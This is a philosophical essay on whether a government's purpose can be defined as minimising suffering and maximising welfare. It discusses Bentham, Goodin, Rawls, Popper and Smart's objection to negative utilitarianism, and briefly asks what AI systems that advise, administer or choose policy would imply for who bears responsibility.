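# Can a government's purpose be defined as minimising suffering and maximising prosperity? The arguments, and what they imply for government by AI

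## What it means to give a government a purpose

Political philosophers have long asked what governments are for. One answer is that they exist so that their citizens suffer as little and prosper as much as possible. Utilitarian philosophers gave this view its best-known form at the end of the eighteenth century, and since the 1970s economists who study happiness have brought it back into policy debates. Opponents hold that governments exist for something else, such as security, rights or justice, or that no single aim can serve a whole society. The view is unusual for a political ideal because it combines something to minimise with something to maximise, which is how engineers often state goals for computer programs. This raises the question of whether an AI system could pursue the aim in place of elected politicians and officials.

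In its simplest form, the claim is that a government should choose, from the measures available to it, those that leave its citizens with the least suffering and the most prosperity. This describes what a government should do, which is not obviously the same as what it exists to do.

### Four senses of "purpose"

Someone who assigns this purpose to government may be defining what a government is, explaining why anyone may rightly govern, setting a standard for judging governments, or proposing a procedure for their daily decisions. An argument for one of these claims does not establish the others.

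Minimising suffering and maximising prosperity works poorly as a definition of what governments are for. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) denied that the state can be defined by its ends. "There is scarcely any task that some political association has not taken in hand", he wrote, and none that has always belonged to such associations alone. He defined the state instead by its means, as the body that successfully claims to be the only rightful source of physical force within its territory. A dynasty that starves its subjects to build palaces can meet that definition. It would fail a definition based on welfare, even though it is clearly a government. Nor is such a government necessarily like a blunt knife, which has a function but performs it poorly. Knives get their function from the people who make them to cut with, whereas many governments began in conquest,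 with nobody intending the good of the conquered. People can give a government a purpose, as the drafters of a constitution do, but they are then setting a standard, which they need to justify with reasons that a definition cannot supply.

A justification of government has to explain what entitles some people to tax, command and punish the rest. One possible answer is that government improves welfare. The philosopher Marcus Schultz-Bergin, in *Utilitarian Political Philosophy*, argues that much of what makes lives go well, from infrastructure to secure property, depends on large numbers of people following common rules, and that government earns deference by making this possible. But a person can judge governments by welfare and still think their authority rests on something else. The economists Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *A Happy Choice*, call their position mainly utilitarian,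 yet they think it important that citizens should, to a reasonable extent, agree that their government is there for their combined wellbeing. On that view, a government's authority rests partly on citizens' agreement, and welfare is the standard for judging how well it governs.

The distinction between standard and procedure matters most for what follows. Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) gives both. By his standard, a measure of government conforms to the principle of utility when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than to diminish it. His procedure starts with one person whom the measure affects. The legislator values each pleasure and pain it causes that person by intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, includes the later pleasures and pains that follow from the first ones, and subtracts the pains from the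 pleasures. The legislator then does the same for everyone else affected and adds the results together. Bentham did not expect legislators to do this before every decision, but he asked them to keep the procedure in mind and thought their reasoning would be more exact the more closely it followed it.

If a parliament raises the tax-free allowance for low earners and pays for it by closing an exemption that high earners use, someone who accepts the welfare standard will ask, five years on, whether citizens' lives went better than they would have under the alternatives. She need not want the tax office to apply the same test to each taxpayer. An inspector who set every bill to maximise welfare would have to guess at people's states of mind, and would charge a contented ascetic more than an anxious spender on the same income. Nobody could work out in advance what they owed, and everybody would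 have a motive to appear unhappy. If the damage from all this exceeded the gains from better-fitted bills, a fixed schedule of rates would produce more welfare, so she should prefer it by her own standard.

Schultz-Bergin makes the same point about whole governments. He compares a democracy that passes somewhat imperfect laws, which people obey willingly, with a utilitarian dictator who always picks the best policy but whose subjects reject her rule. She has to force people to obey, and the resulting fear and violence themselves reduce welfare. He argues that in many such cases the dictator produces less welfare overall. This is a thought experiment without data, and it doesn't apply to a dictator whose subjects come to accept her. But it shows that choosing the best policy in each case can fail to produce the best result. A defender of the welfare standard can therefore ask officials to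 follow fixed rules, or to reason about welfare directly where policy is still open, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin does in his defence of utilitarianism for public officials.

### The basic terms

Suppose the reform affects three citizens, Ada, Ben and Carla. On a scale from 0 to 10, their lives now rate 3, 6 and 9, and after the reform they would rate 5, 6 and 8.

These numbers stand for welfare, or wellbeing, which means how well a person's life goes for that person. Ada's chronic illness lowers her welfare even if it makes her a more dutiful employee. Theories differ on whether welfare consists of feelings, satisfied preferences or certain goods such as health and friendship.

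Welfarism is the view that one should rank states of society only by the welfare of the people in them. For a welfarist, two countries where Ada, Ben and Carla have welfare levels of 5, 6 and 8 are equally good, even if a parliament passed the tax law in one and a military ruler decreed it in the other.

Utilitarianism is welfarism plus the rule that the best act or institution is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. A utilitarian prefers the reform to the present tax because it raises total welfare from 18 to 19.

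An objective function is a rule that gives every outcome one number, which a decision-maker tries to make as large as possible. A finance ministry that ranked tax plans purely by the revenue they raise would be using revenue as its objective function.

A social welfare function is an objective function for a society, computed from the welfare levels of its members. One such function adds up everyone's welfare. Another uses only the welfare of the worst-off person, which is 3 under the present tax and 5 under the reform.

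A rival plan might put the three at 2, 8 and 10. Its sum of 20 is higher than the reform's, but it is the worst of the three plans when they are judged by their lowest level. Both functions are welfarist, so telling a government to maximise citizens' welfare does not settle which to use. Bentham's wording is also loose, because doing "more good than harm" is a weaker requirement than doing "as much as possible". The reform passes his test, yet the rival plan is better by the sum he had in mind.

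The claim also names two quantities, suffering and prosperity, but an objective function needs one. Bentham saw no difficulty in this because he thought that adding to the sum of a person's pleasures was the same as reducing the sum of their pains. Others, including Karl Popper, have denied that pleasure and pain trade off so smoothly. Popper wanted governments to fight avoidable suffering and leave happiness to private effort.

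### A short history of the formula

Bentham published *A Fragment on Government* anonymously in 1776. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* quotes the book's "fundamental axiom", that "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is the measure of right and wrong. Bentham applied the idea to the state in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, where he wrote that "the business of government is to promote the happiness of the society", by punishing and rewarding. He held that the community is a fictitious body whose interest is the sum of its members' interests. He also wrote that the legislator has little to do with handing out pleasures and deals mainly with harmful acts and the punishments that deter them.

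Bentham held that the only right end of government is the greatest happiness of the greatest number. In a note of 1822 he recalled that Alexander Wedderburn, a law officer of the Crown and later Lord Chancellor, had called this principle dangerous. Bentham agreed that it was dangerous to any government whose actual end is the happiness of one ruler and a few favourites. His remark makes sense only if the principle is a standard that real governments can fail, not a description of how they behave.

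The American Declaration of Independence, also of 1776, often appears in the same tradition, but it fits loosely. Its signers held that governments derive their just powers from the consent of the governed, and that people institute them to secure rights, among them life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. A right to pursue happiness puts no duty on anyone to maximise it. The signers mention happiness as a result only later, where they allow a people to replace a government that destroys the ends it was instituted for with one that seems "most likely to effect their Safety and Happiness".

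In the second part of *The Rights of Man* (dated to March 1792 by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Paine*), Thomas Paine wrote that a government, whatever its form, "ought to have no other object than the general happiness". He complained that European governments produced wretchedness through war and the taxes that paid for it, a system he reckoned consumed more than a quarter of mankind's labour every year. His statement of government's purpose left open how much a government should do. In *Common Sense* (1776), he had written that society promotes our happiness positively and government only "negatively by restraining our vices". In 1792 he still wanted cheap government and lower taxes, but he also proposed pensions for the old and allowances for poor families with children.

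In the nineteenth century, economists adopted the utilitarian vocabulary and the argument that taxing the rich to help the poor raises total satisfaction, because an extra pound brings more satisfaction to a poor person than to a rich one. The British economist Lionel Robbins disputed that comparison in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that we can observe what Ada would give up to get something else, and the same for Carla, but that no observation establishes that Ada's gain from the reform is larger than Carla's loss. Without that comparison, nobody has measured the 18 and the 19 in the tax example. Robbins accepted that people compare satisfactions all the time, but held that they are making a value judgement that economics cannot verify. Robert Mulligan's *Robbins as Innovator* therefore goes too far in crediting him with demonstrating that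 such comparisons are a fallacy. If Robbins was right, a government could still follow the utilitarian standard, but it could not present the result as a scientific finding.

Robbins's position was more or less dominant among economists for decades, as Frijters and colleagues recount. The opposing view began to revive with a few isolated works, above all a 1974 article in which Richard Easterlin argued that economic growth raises a country's average happiness only up to a fairly low level of income. The revival sped up in the 1990s, when economists began to use survey answers about happiness as a measure of utility. These answers supply the numbers that Robbins thought were missing, but comparing them still requires assuming that a 6 from Ada means the same as a 6 from Carla. Frijters and colleagues reply that an imperfect measure can still be useful, and they point to health economics, where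 rough measures of a treatment's benefit improved over decades of use. The British Treasury's 2018 guidance accepted wellbeing as a valid aim for new policies, but a year later Frijters and colleagues conceded that government did not yet routinely evaluate national policy by it.

### Rival purposes

Several of the philosophers who did most to shape Western ideas of government gave it a purpose other than improving people's happiness. Frijters and colleagues therefore overstate the agreement when they write that over 300 years it has become completely normal in the West to assume that the state should improve the happiness of its population.

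In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes says the purpose of government is security. He argues that without a common power to keep them in awe, people live in continual fear of violent death, so they have reason to submit to a sovereign who keeps the peace.

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that people unite under a government to protect the rights they already have to life, liberty and possessions. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), concluded from this that a state may guard citizens against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts, but may not tax some of them to improve the lives of others.

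John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society's basic institutions should secure fair terms of cooperation among free and equal citizens, and that equal basic liberties should come before any gain in total welfare. He objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" (quoted in Schultz-Bergin).

Aristotle held in the *Politics* that cities form so that people can survive, but exist so that people can live well. He thought living well meant exercising virtue, so in his view good laws train citizens in good character, whether or not they want it.

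Some of these purposes conflict with the welfare standard more than others. A utilitarian can accept Hobbes's central point, because people who live in fear live badly. Schultz-Bergin does accept it, though he thinks Hobbes may overstate it, and he rejects the police state that Hobbes might accept to keep order. A utilitarian can also support most of Locke's rights, as rules that usually increase welfare. Nozick's view can't be reconciled with the standard in this way. If the tax reform takes from Carla what is rightfully hers, he would not count the rise from 18 to 19, or even a rise to 25, as a reason to do it.

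### Advising, administering and choosing

An AI system could advise on the tax reform, administer it or choose its terms. A system that advises would forecast how each plan would affect different households, and parliament would then decide. One that administers would assess returns and send out bills under the tax act, using rules and rates set by people. One that chooses would set the rates and exemptions itself. Only this last arrangement is AI-run government, in which AI systems choose public measures.

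Weber drew a similar line between civil servants and political leaders. He held that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out an order conscientiously even when she thinks it wrong, while a leader bears a personal responsibility that "he cannot and must not reject or transfer". An AI system that administers has the civil servant's job, but one that chooses would have the leader's, and it is far from clear who would then bear the leader's responsibility.

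These distinctions can be unclear in practice, and what matters is who actually chooses among the measures the law permits. A minister who signs every recommendation unread has handed over that choice, even if the minister formally holds the power to decide. So has a legislature that instructs a system to charge everyone "a fair amount" without specifying anything further.

Citizens can hold a government to the welfare standard under any of these arrangements. A choosing system with welfare as its objective function, however, would use the standard to make decisions, and would attempt the calculation that Bentham, largely for practical reasons, did not expect of legislators. He listed thirty-two circumstances, from health to professed religion, that change how much pleasure or pain a person gets from the same cause, and he admitted that officials could assess some of them only through visible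 proxies such as age and rank. More data and faster computation would reduce that difficulty. They would do much less about the other problem in the tax example, which is how taxpayers respond. People plan badly when they cannot predict their obligations, make themselves look miserable when they gain by it, and comply only under threat when they do not accept their rulers.

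## The argument that government exists for its citizens' welfare

People who think that government exists for its citizens' welfare seldom set out their reasons step by step. Written down as an argument, the reasons look roughly like this:

1. Only what institutions do for people can justify them.
2. What matters to people is how their lives go.
3. Everyone counts equally.
4. More welfare is better than less.

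So a government should promote the total welfare of its citizens.

Defenders of rival accounts of government's purpose all reject one of the premises, or the step from them to the conclusion, even though each premise sounds obviously true.

### The premises and the people who reject them

Governments tax people and imprison some of them, so it is fair to ask what people get in return. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Robert Goodin (1995) allows that a private person might sacrifice herself for an ideal that benefits nobody, but he thinks it plainly wrong for officials to impose such sacrifices on people who refuse them. Rulers, he says, have no right to wage holy wars for gods their subjects no longer believe in. This rules out dynastic glory as a purpose of government. It is harder to show that welfare is government's only purpose. A court that convicts a burglar on fabricated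 evidence may protect the neighbourhood as well as a court that tries him fairly, but most people would still object to it. Nozick denies the premise on similar grounds, because he cares how Carla came by her money and not only what taxing it would do for Ada.

Everyday experience gives some support to the claim that what matters to people is how their lives go. Someone who explains why she wants a job, a hip operation or a safe street will usually end up talking about her own life going better, or the life of someone she loves. Survey evidence supports the claim too. Frijters and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors offered people imaginary choices, such as a higher income with less sleep or the reverse, and asked both which option they would choose and which would make them happier. In 16 of the 17 choices, no more than a quarter of respondents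 chose the option they thought would make them less happy. Adding students' ratings of the options on eleven other aspects of life, including control and sense of purpose, raised the share of variation in choices that the statistical model explained only from 38 to 41 per cent.

Those were hypothetical choices about the respondents' own lives, so they are weak evidence of what people want from a court or a parliament. A widow may want to know how her husband died in police custody even though she expects the truth to make her more miserable. She would resent an official who withheld it to protect her welfare. A defender of the premise can reply that knowing the truth is part of her welfare. But if welfare includes whatever a person cares about, the premise becomes true by definition and no longer favours happiness over rights. Locke has to reject the more substantial version of the premise,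 because the government he describes protects what belongs to people whether or not this improves their lives.

Utilitarians express the claim that everyone counts equally in a phrase that Goodin attributes to Bentham, "each counts for one and no one counts for more than one". Anyone who thinks his own welfare matters more than his neighbour's must give the neighbour a reason other than rank or birth. Aristotle disagreed, and held that some human beings are slaves by nature. Few people now agree with him, but who "everyone" includes is still disputed. Schultz-Bergin applies Bentham's phrase regardless of where people were born or live, and concludes that states have no general right to keep immigrants out. He also gives people who don't yet exist the same weight as the living. Taken at face value, then, the premise supports a government that works for everybody's welfare, and gives no reason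 to limit the conclusion to citizens.

Goodin defends a state's special duty to its citizens as a division of labour that serves people in general. Everyone may do better if each state looks after particular people than if all states try to look after everybody, much as patients in a hospital do better when each is assigned a doctor. This defence holds only to the extent that the division of labour works. If a hospital assigned its sickest patients to doctors who had no medicines, the assignments would not justify the other doctors in ignoring them.

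Almost nobody denies that more welfare is better than less when no one loses by it. If a government could lift Ada from 3 to 5 at no cost to anyone, it would have to justify not doing so. Hobbes comes closest to disagreeing, at least about what subjects may demand. He thought they owe obedience to a sovereign who keeps them safe, even if another ruler would make them happier. The premise is harder to defend when somebody loses, as Carla does under the tax reform. Goodin points out that a government that made only changes harmful to nobody could make hardly any large ones, and would leave the existing distribution of wealth largely unchanged. So the premise has to cover cases in which one person's gain outweighs another's loss, and Robbins doubted that anyone could establish that a gain does outweigh a loss.

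Goodin replies to Robbins that officials don't need to know what Ada feels if they compare what would serve people's lives, such as food and health, because they can see who is short of those. He adds that anyone sceptical about other people's feelings should be just as sceptical about what other people mean when they speak, yet people still manage to hold conversations. This is a good answer when one person is hungry and another is not. It helps less with the tax reform, where Ada might gain a warmer flat and Carla might lose the violin lessons her daughter loves.

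Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because none of them requires adding up people's welfare. Ranking plans by the worst-off person's welfare also counts everyone equally, in the sense that the ranking would stay the same if Ada and Carla swapped places. It favours more welfare over less whenever the worst-off person gains, yet it rules out the rival tax plan, which has the highest total but leaves Ada at 2. To justify ranking plans by total welfare, the argument needs a further premise, that a point of welfare counts the same whoever receives it. Rawls rejects this premise. He accepts that citizens are equals but denies that large gains for Ben and Carla can make up for Ada's loss.

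Even if something would be good, it doesn't follow that a government should do it. It would be good if somebody taught Ben to swim, but that doesn't mean the state has to. Goodin tries to fill this gap. Suppose people agree that something ought to be done, such as relieving a famine, but each reasonably says that it isn't his job. Goodin argues that if the job belongs to nobody in particular, it belongs to all of them together, and that where only coordinated action will work, they ought to organise themselves so that they can act. The state is such an organisation, and it may require everyone to play a part. But the argument starts from things people already agree ought to be done, which easily include famine relief but may not include raising Ben from 6 to 7.

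### Utilitarianism as a morality for officials

Critics have long found utilitarianism repellent as a personal morality. It requires a father to give his own child no more weight than a stranger's, replaces affection with calculation, and can oblige a conscientious person to give away nearly everything she has. Goodin largely concedes this, but he argues that the same features make utilitarianism suitable for public officials.

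A father should feed his own children first, but an official who did the same while running a disaster relief programme would be corrupt. Friends shouldn't calculate the effects of every kindness, but a minister who acts without thinking about the effects is a danger to the public. Goodin borrows an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought the strongest criticism of the British and French invasion of Suez in 1956 was that the two governments had acted so unthinkingly. Government also reduces the problem of excessive demands. A charitable individual has to make up for all the people who give nothing, but a government can tax everyone, so each person's share is smaller.

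Goodin adds that officials have to judge a policy by its overall effects, because they can't know which individuals it will harm. A law that requires seat belts will kill a few people by trapping them in burning cars from which the crash would otherwise have thrown them clear. Legislators can't tell who those people will be, but they know that belts save far more lives than they take. Goodin applies the same reasoning to income support, citing American evidence that transfer programmes reduced the supply of labour by 4.8 per cent and poverty by 75 per cent. He leaves open whether the reduction in poverty justifies the loss of labour, but thinks that anyone deciding has to compare the two figures.

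Officials who work with averages also have to work through general rules, and Goodin thinks utilitarians should welcome this. Like the fixed tax schedule, such rules let people plan, and people can apply simple ones to themselves without police. He uses this point to answer the common objection that utilitarian officials would hang an innocent man to stop a riot. He argues that such a policy would defeat itself. Punishment deters crime because it falls on the guilty and spares everybody else. If the state also punishes innocent people when convenient, people gain less by staying innocent, and more of them will be tempted into crime.

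Goodin's later paper, *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (1998), bases the case on the responsibilities that come with a public role, and extends it to citizens and voters. When Carla votes on the tax reform, she would then have to judge it by what it does for all three of them, not just by her own bill.

The economist Leland Yeager, reviewing the 1995 book for the Independent Institute, was unconvinced by the contrast between public and private life. He argued that sound private morality also relies on rules and settled character, so general rules cannot be what makes utilitarianism suitable for officials in particular. He also complained that Goodin ignored public choice theory, whose proponents expect politicians and officials to pursue their own interests as other people do. Goodin had written that representatives who want to be re-elected cannot stray too far from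 citizens' long-term interests. Yeager's second objection does not refute the welfare standard, but it is more damaging in practice because it is a reason to be wary of giving officials wide discretion to pursue that standard.

Goodin himself notes a more basic limit. He says that working with averages and general rules does not force officials to be utilitarians, and only determines what kind of utilitarians they can be if they choose to be. An official who enforces Locke's property rights can be just as impartial and rely just as much on general rules. Goodin has therefore shown that several objections to utilitarianism lose force when it guides officials, but not that officials should aim at welfare. Part of his case also depends on officials not knowing how a rule will affect each person. If a government could predict which drivers a seat belt would trap, it could exempt them, and the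 reason for treating everyone alike would then have to be that people need to know what the law will require of them.

### Government house utilitarianism

A government that follows rules in public might still break them in private. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reproduces a passage in which the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick agrees that honesty, keeping promises and obeying the law generally promote the common happiness. He then considers the worry that someone who looked only at consequences would often allow exceptions to rules that common sense treats as absolute. He concluded that it can be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do, or to recommend, openly.

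Bernard Williams named this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. He attacked it in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), and again with the economist Amartya Sen in the introduction to their collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). They object that the doctrine permits an elite to run a society by a morality that the other members do not share and may not know about. Suppose the finance ministry announces that the same tax schedule applies to everyone, but secretly waives the bills of the people who would be hurt most by paying. Total welfare might rise, but the ministry would have decided which facts about their government citizens can be trusted with, and citizens can't argue against a policy they don't know exists.

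Goodin adopts the insulting name for his own position but tries to drop the secrecy. He calls secret rule an unwelcome conclusion, though he admits that as a utilitarian he can't reject it before calculating its effects on welfare. He argues that the calculation will nearly always favour openness. A policy lasts for years and affects many people, so they work out what it is from what officials do. Even if each exception to a rule stays hidden, the habit of making exceptions is much harder to hide, and once people discover it they will stop relying on any rule. Even the first secret exception carries that risk. In a truly exceptional case, Goodin suggests, the government might do best to announce the exception and give its reasons. He thinks the deeper fault in Sidgwick's version is that it does away with politics. Public calculations of welfare are rough, and in Goodin's version citizens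 and their representatives argue about how much weight to give each consideration.

This shows that secrecy is usually imprudent, but it does not give citizens a claim to know how their rulers decide. The calculation also depends on the risk of discovery, which officials have to estimate and would like to believe is small. The reply also does not cover a government that publishes its rules but hides its reasons. The ministry could publish the tax schedule, apply it exactly, and describe the tax as payment for public services when it had chosen the rates to maximise total welfare. If this leaked, it would not disrupt anyone's plans, because the rates would be the ones in the schedule. Goodin's argument from shattered expectations has little force in this case, although many taxpayers would feel lied to.

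*Secrecy in consequentialism (2010)*, an article in defence of Sidgwick, instead accepts that secrecy is sometimes right, and argues that we can have good reason to accept a moral theory while disapproving of some of what it implies. Secrecy may be tolerable in a private person who tells a kind lie, but it is much harder to accept in a government. Rulers who conceal the standard they follow can't be held to it, and Bentham had valued the principle of utility partly as a way of exposing rulers who governed for themselves.

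### Wellbeing as a declared goal

Frijters and colleagues want government to make wellbeing its explicit goal. They observe that British government departments mostly pursue narrower targets, such as exam results, physical health or the number of police officers. A minister cannot use these targets to judge whether another teacher would do more good than another police officer. If all departments aimed at wellbeing, they would have a common basis for comparing their work.

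They favour measuring life satisfaction, the rating that people give their own lives from 0 to 10. They prefer it partly for technical reasons, because the question is cheap to include in a survey and nearly everyone answers it. They also have a political reason, which is that the question lets citizens judge their own lives instead of leaving the judgement to an expert index of the good life. As evidence that the answers mean something, they point out that friends and family can roughly guess a person's rating, and that workers who report low satisfaction with a job are more likely to leave it later.

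Frijters and colleagues think a government that took life-satisfaction ratings seriously would change its priorities. In British survey data, income, education, work, partnership, criminal convictions, and physical and mental health together explain 19 per cent of the variation in adults' life satisfaction. Income accounts for only about a tenth of that explained part, and mental health for much more. They conclude that the easiest gains now lie in mental health and social relationships, for example in teaching emotional skills at school. The figures alone can't establish this, because they show who is satisfied at present, not what spending an extra million pounds would change. Some third factor may also make a person more likely both to be diagnosed with depression and to rate their life poorly. Frijters and colleagues acknowledge this and call for many local experiments. Their model is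 the British Empire's network of botanical gardens, which gave farmers new plants while Kew collected reports of where the plants grew.

Frijters and colleagues add a condition that citizens should broadly agree to the goal, which is more important than its place in a footnote suggests. They describe it as a strong element of contractarianism, the view that political authority rests on an agreement among the governed. Once citizens have agreed, they judge policy by its consequences, using the best measure currently available. The condition is in effect a fifth premise, and the other four don't establish it. Frijters and colleagues appeal to a long intellectual tradition, but a tradition among philosophers and economists is weak evidence that voters agree, and they themselves report a suspicion that pursuing happiness is futile and childish. A high rating doesn't show agreement either, because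 Ben can rate his life a 6 without authorising anyone to raise it to 7.

### Government as coordinator

Goodin's officials and the Whitehall reformers both compare policies by how much good they do. Schultz-Bergin, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, gives government the less direct role of making cooperation among strangers possible. A baker who opens a shop has to buy ovens years before she earns back their cost. Unless she can count on others to leave her property alone, she would be foolish to start, or would have to spend her profits on guards. By making and enforcing property law, government gives her enough security to start. Schultz-Bergin thinks government's main function is to maintain a framework in which people can pursue their own projects and relationships, rather than to deliver welfare to them directly.

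The framework lasts only if most people usually comply, including with laws they think mistaken. Schultz-Bergin uses patterns of behaviour to explain why a utilitarian should comply. Each time the losers of an election accept the result, they help to sustain a practice that benefits everyone, even if their own candidate would have governed better. This reason applies only where enough other people are likely to comply too, and an emergency can override it, as when a hiker caught in a blizzard needs to break into a cabin.

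This version avoids some of the problems of maximising welfare directly. Officials don't need to know what would make the baker happy, because she generally knows better than they do and bears the consequences of her own mistakes. But many different frameworks would let people cooperate. Property law with a heavy inheritance tax and property law with none would both protect the bakery, but they would leave Ada and Carla with very different lives. To choose between them, a government needs some standard beyond coordination. Schultz-Bergin's standard is still welfare, and he applies it directly to particular policies. He favours a basic income, an equal payment to everybody, partly because schemes that require proof of need miss many of the people they are meant for. So his account of coordination explains how government serves welfare. It gives no separate reason to think welfare is government's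 purpose, and a follower of Hobbes or Locke could accept most of it.

### A government that nobody chose

Suppose a richer neighbour annexes the country where Ada, Ben and Carla live, without any fighting. The new administration runs better clinics and honest courts, and after five years the three citizens' welfare has gone from 3, 6 and 9 to 5, 7 and 9. Nobody asked them beforehand, and they cannot vote the administration out. The welfare figures already include any resentment they feel.

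If the four premises are true, the annexation exposed a failure by the old government, which could apparently have run better clinics and didn't. Its citizens lived worse as a result. The new rulers ought to keep the clinics open. The missing premise about adding up doesn't matter in this case, because nobody has lost. The argument does at least support the claim that a government owes its citizens an explanation if it could make their lives better and fails to do so.

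The argument does not give the annexing state a right to be there. Its premises concern what institutions should achieve, not who may run them. A stranger who lets himself into a neglected house and mends the roof does not become its owner. Schultz-Bergin might reply, as he does with his utilitarian dictator, that rulers whom people reject have to spend so much on force that welfare falls, but in this case it rose. He also holds, with Mill and Raz, that choosing one's own projects is part of living well. That protects Ben's freedom to choose a trade or a religion, which an annexing power could leave him, but it does much less to protect his say in who governs.

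Defenders of the argument can reply more convincingly that hardly anyone has consented to any government. Ada was born under her old government and never agreed to it. If the annexation is illegitimate because it lacked consent, nearly every existing state seems to be illegitimate too. A democrat can answer that Ada could at least help to remove her old rulers, and that this matters even if it falls short of consent. But that answer relies on a view about political equality that is not among the four premises.

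The condition that Frijters and colleagues add would at first count against the annexation, since nobody has agreed to the new rulers' goals. But the new administration runs the schools and might use them to produce that agreement. Goodin holds that a utilitarian government may properly shape what people come to want, and he suggests that people could be quite content with preferences that a planner had instilled in them because they were easy to satisfy. In thirty years a survey might find broad agreement that the administration exists for its citizens' wellbeing. If that agreement is enough, any government with good schools can meet the condition in time. Otherwise, the condition must specify which kinds of agreement count, and ranking outcomes by welfare cannot settle that.

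## Minimising suffering

The argument from the four premises treats welfare as a single quantity, so a government can raise the total by making contented people happier as well as by helping miserable ones. Some philosophers have thought that governments should take on only the first of the two tasks in the original claim, reducing suffering. Ada's illness seems to warrant public help in a way that Ben's wish to get from 6 to 7 does not.

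### What counts as suffering

Suffering is experience that feels bad, on the whole, to the person having it. Grief and dread are suffering as much as toothache is.

Pain can occur without suffering. In *National Time Accounting* (2009), Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues asked about 4,000 Americans how they had felt at particular times the previous day. People reported more pain than average while exercising, yet exercise was one of the activities least likely to feel bad overall. In their *Rejoinder* (2009) to critics, they contrast a runner who feels happiness more strongly than pain with a runner who has just sprained his ankle.

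An unmet preference need not involve suffering either. If Ben dies painlessly in his sleep at forty, his death prevents nearly everything he wanted from the next forty years, but he doesn't suffer. Meeting a preference can also cause suffering, as when the widow who wanted to know how her husband died in custody finds out and suffers more as a result.

Low life satisfaction is also different from feeling bad day to day. Someone who spends a year nursing a dying parent may have miserable days and still rate her life highly, because she is doing what she thinks she should. Krueger and colleagues also found that the two measures diverged when they compared women in Columbus, Ohio, with women in Rennes, France. The Americans were twice as likely to call themselves very satisfied with their lives (26 per cent against 13), but they spent more of their waking time in an unpleasant state (18.8 per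 cent against 16). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because French women may avoid the top of the scale. A larger share of the French women than of the Americans called themselves either "satisfied" or "very satisfied".

### Popper's proposal

Karl Popper proposed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that governments should make the fight against avoidable misery a recognised aim of policy. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, an unsigned essay, quotes his view that the increase of happiness "should be left, in the main, to private initiative". Under this proposal, the state should treat Ada's illness and leave Ben to seek his extra point through his own efforts and his friends.

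Popper's main reason was that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He also denied that one person's pleasure can make up for another's pain, which rules out the kind of sum Bentham had in mind. But the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), points out that Popper's comparison varies two things at once, since it sets relief against added happiness and also a badly off person against a well-off one. Suppose the government could either spare Carla, at 9, a mild headache, or give Ada, at 3, an evening of pleasure that does nothing for her symptoms. Anyone who would choose Ada's evening is moved at least partly by how badly off she is, and how much extra weight the worst off should get is a separate question from whether relief matters more than added happiness.

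Popper also thought that ethics becomes clearer when we state its demands negatively. People seem to agree more readily about evils than about goods, as his critic R. N. Smart conceded. Citizens who disagree about the good life can agree that famine and torture are bad. They agree less once they have to rank evils, for example when a health budget can pay for treating either depression or back pain, but not both.

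Popper's political reason was that pursuing the greatest happiness can easily become an excuse for a benevolent dictatorship. A ruler who claims to know what will make people happy can use that claim to dismiss their objections. Popper preferred to reform one institution at a time. Yet the unsigned essay observes that abolishing suffering would take planning on the utopian scale he feared. His aim is modest only if a government deals with particular evils and accepts that it will never end all suffering.

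Popper named two other principles alongside this one, that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* quotes him calling the three "the most important principles of humanitarian and equalitarian ethics".

### The ruler who could destroy humanity

Negative utilitarianism is the view that reducing suffering is the only aim, or has priority over increasing happiness. The best-known objection to it is in R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply to Popper.

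Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can kill every human being instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die of natural causes. If he uses it, no human being will suffer again. So a ruler whose only duty is to minimise suffering has a duty to use it. Since using it would be wicked, that cannot be a ruler's only duty. A utilitarian of Bentham's kind can object that the weapon also destroys all the happiness those people would have had, but someone who counts only suffering can't. An objective function that measures only suffering reaches its best value when nobody is left to suffer.

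Smart knew that Popper had two other principles, one of them against tyranny, and that a ruler who exterminates his subjects is presumably a tyrant. He didn't think this ruled out the extermination. If we resist tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, that reason doesn't apply when the weapon leaves nobody alive to suffer. If we instead ban tyranny regardless of whether it causes misery, the ban conflicts with the duty to reduce suffering, and Smart thought that anyone who took that duty seriously would put it before the ban.

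His last step is the weakest. A person can take a duty seriously and still think that other duties limit it. A doctor, for example, will not take one patient's kidney to cure another. But Popper left himself open to the earlier step. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that he described the fight against tyranny as an attempt to safeguard his other two principles. That leaves toleration as the principle that could rule out the ruler's action, and it seems to do so, since a ruler who kills peaceable citizens is not tolerating them.

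Ord reports that Popper agreed Smart's conclusion follows if "minimise suffering" is the criterion of right action, but replied that he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. The Center thinks Ord has this backwards. Popper called the fight against suffering a duty, nowhere confined it to officials, and described misery as the most urgent problem of rational public policy. Both sides agree that he was not a negative utilitarian. On either reading, he gave governments an aim restricted by other principles, unlike the aim of Smart's ruler.

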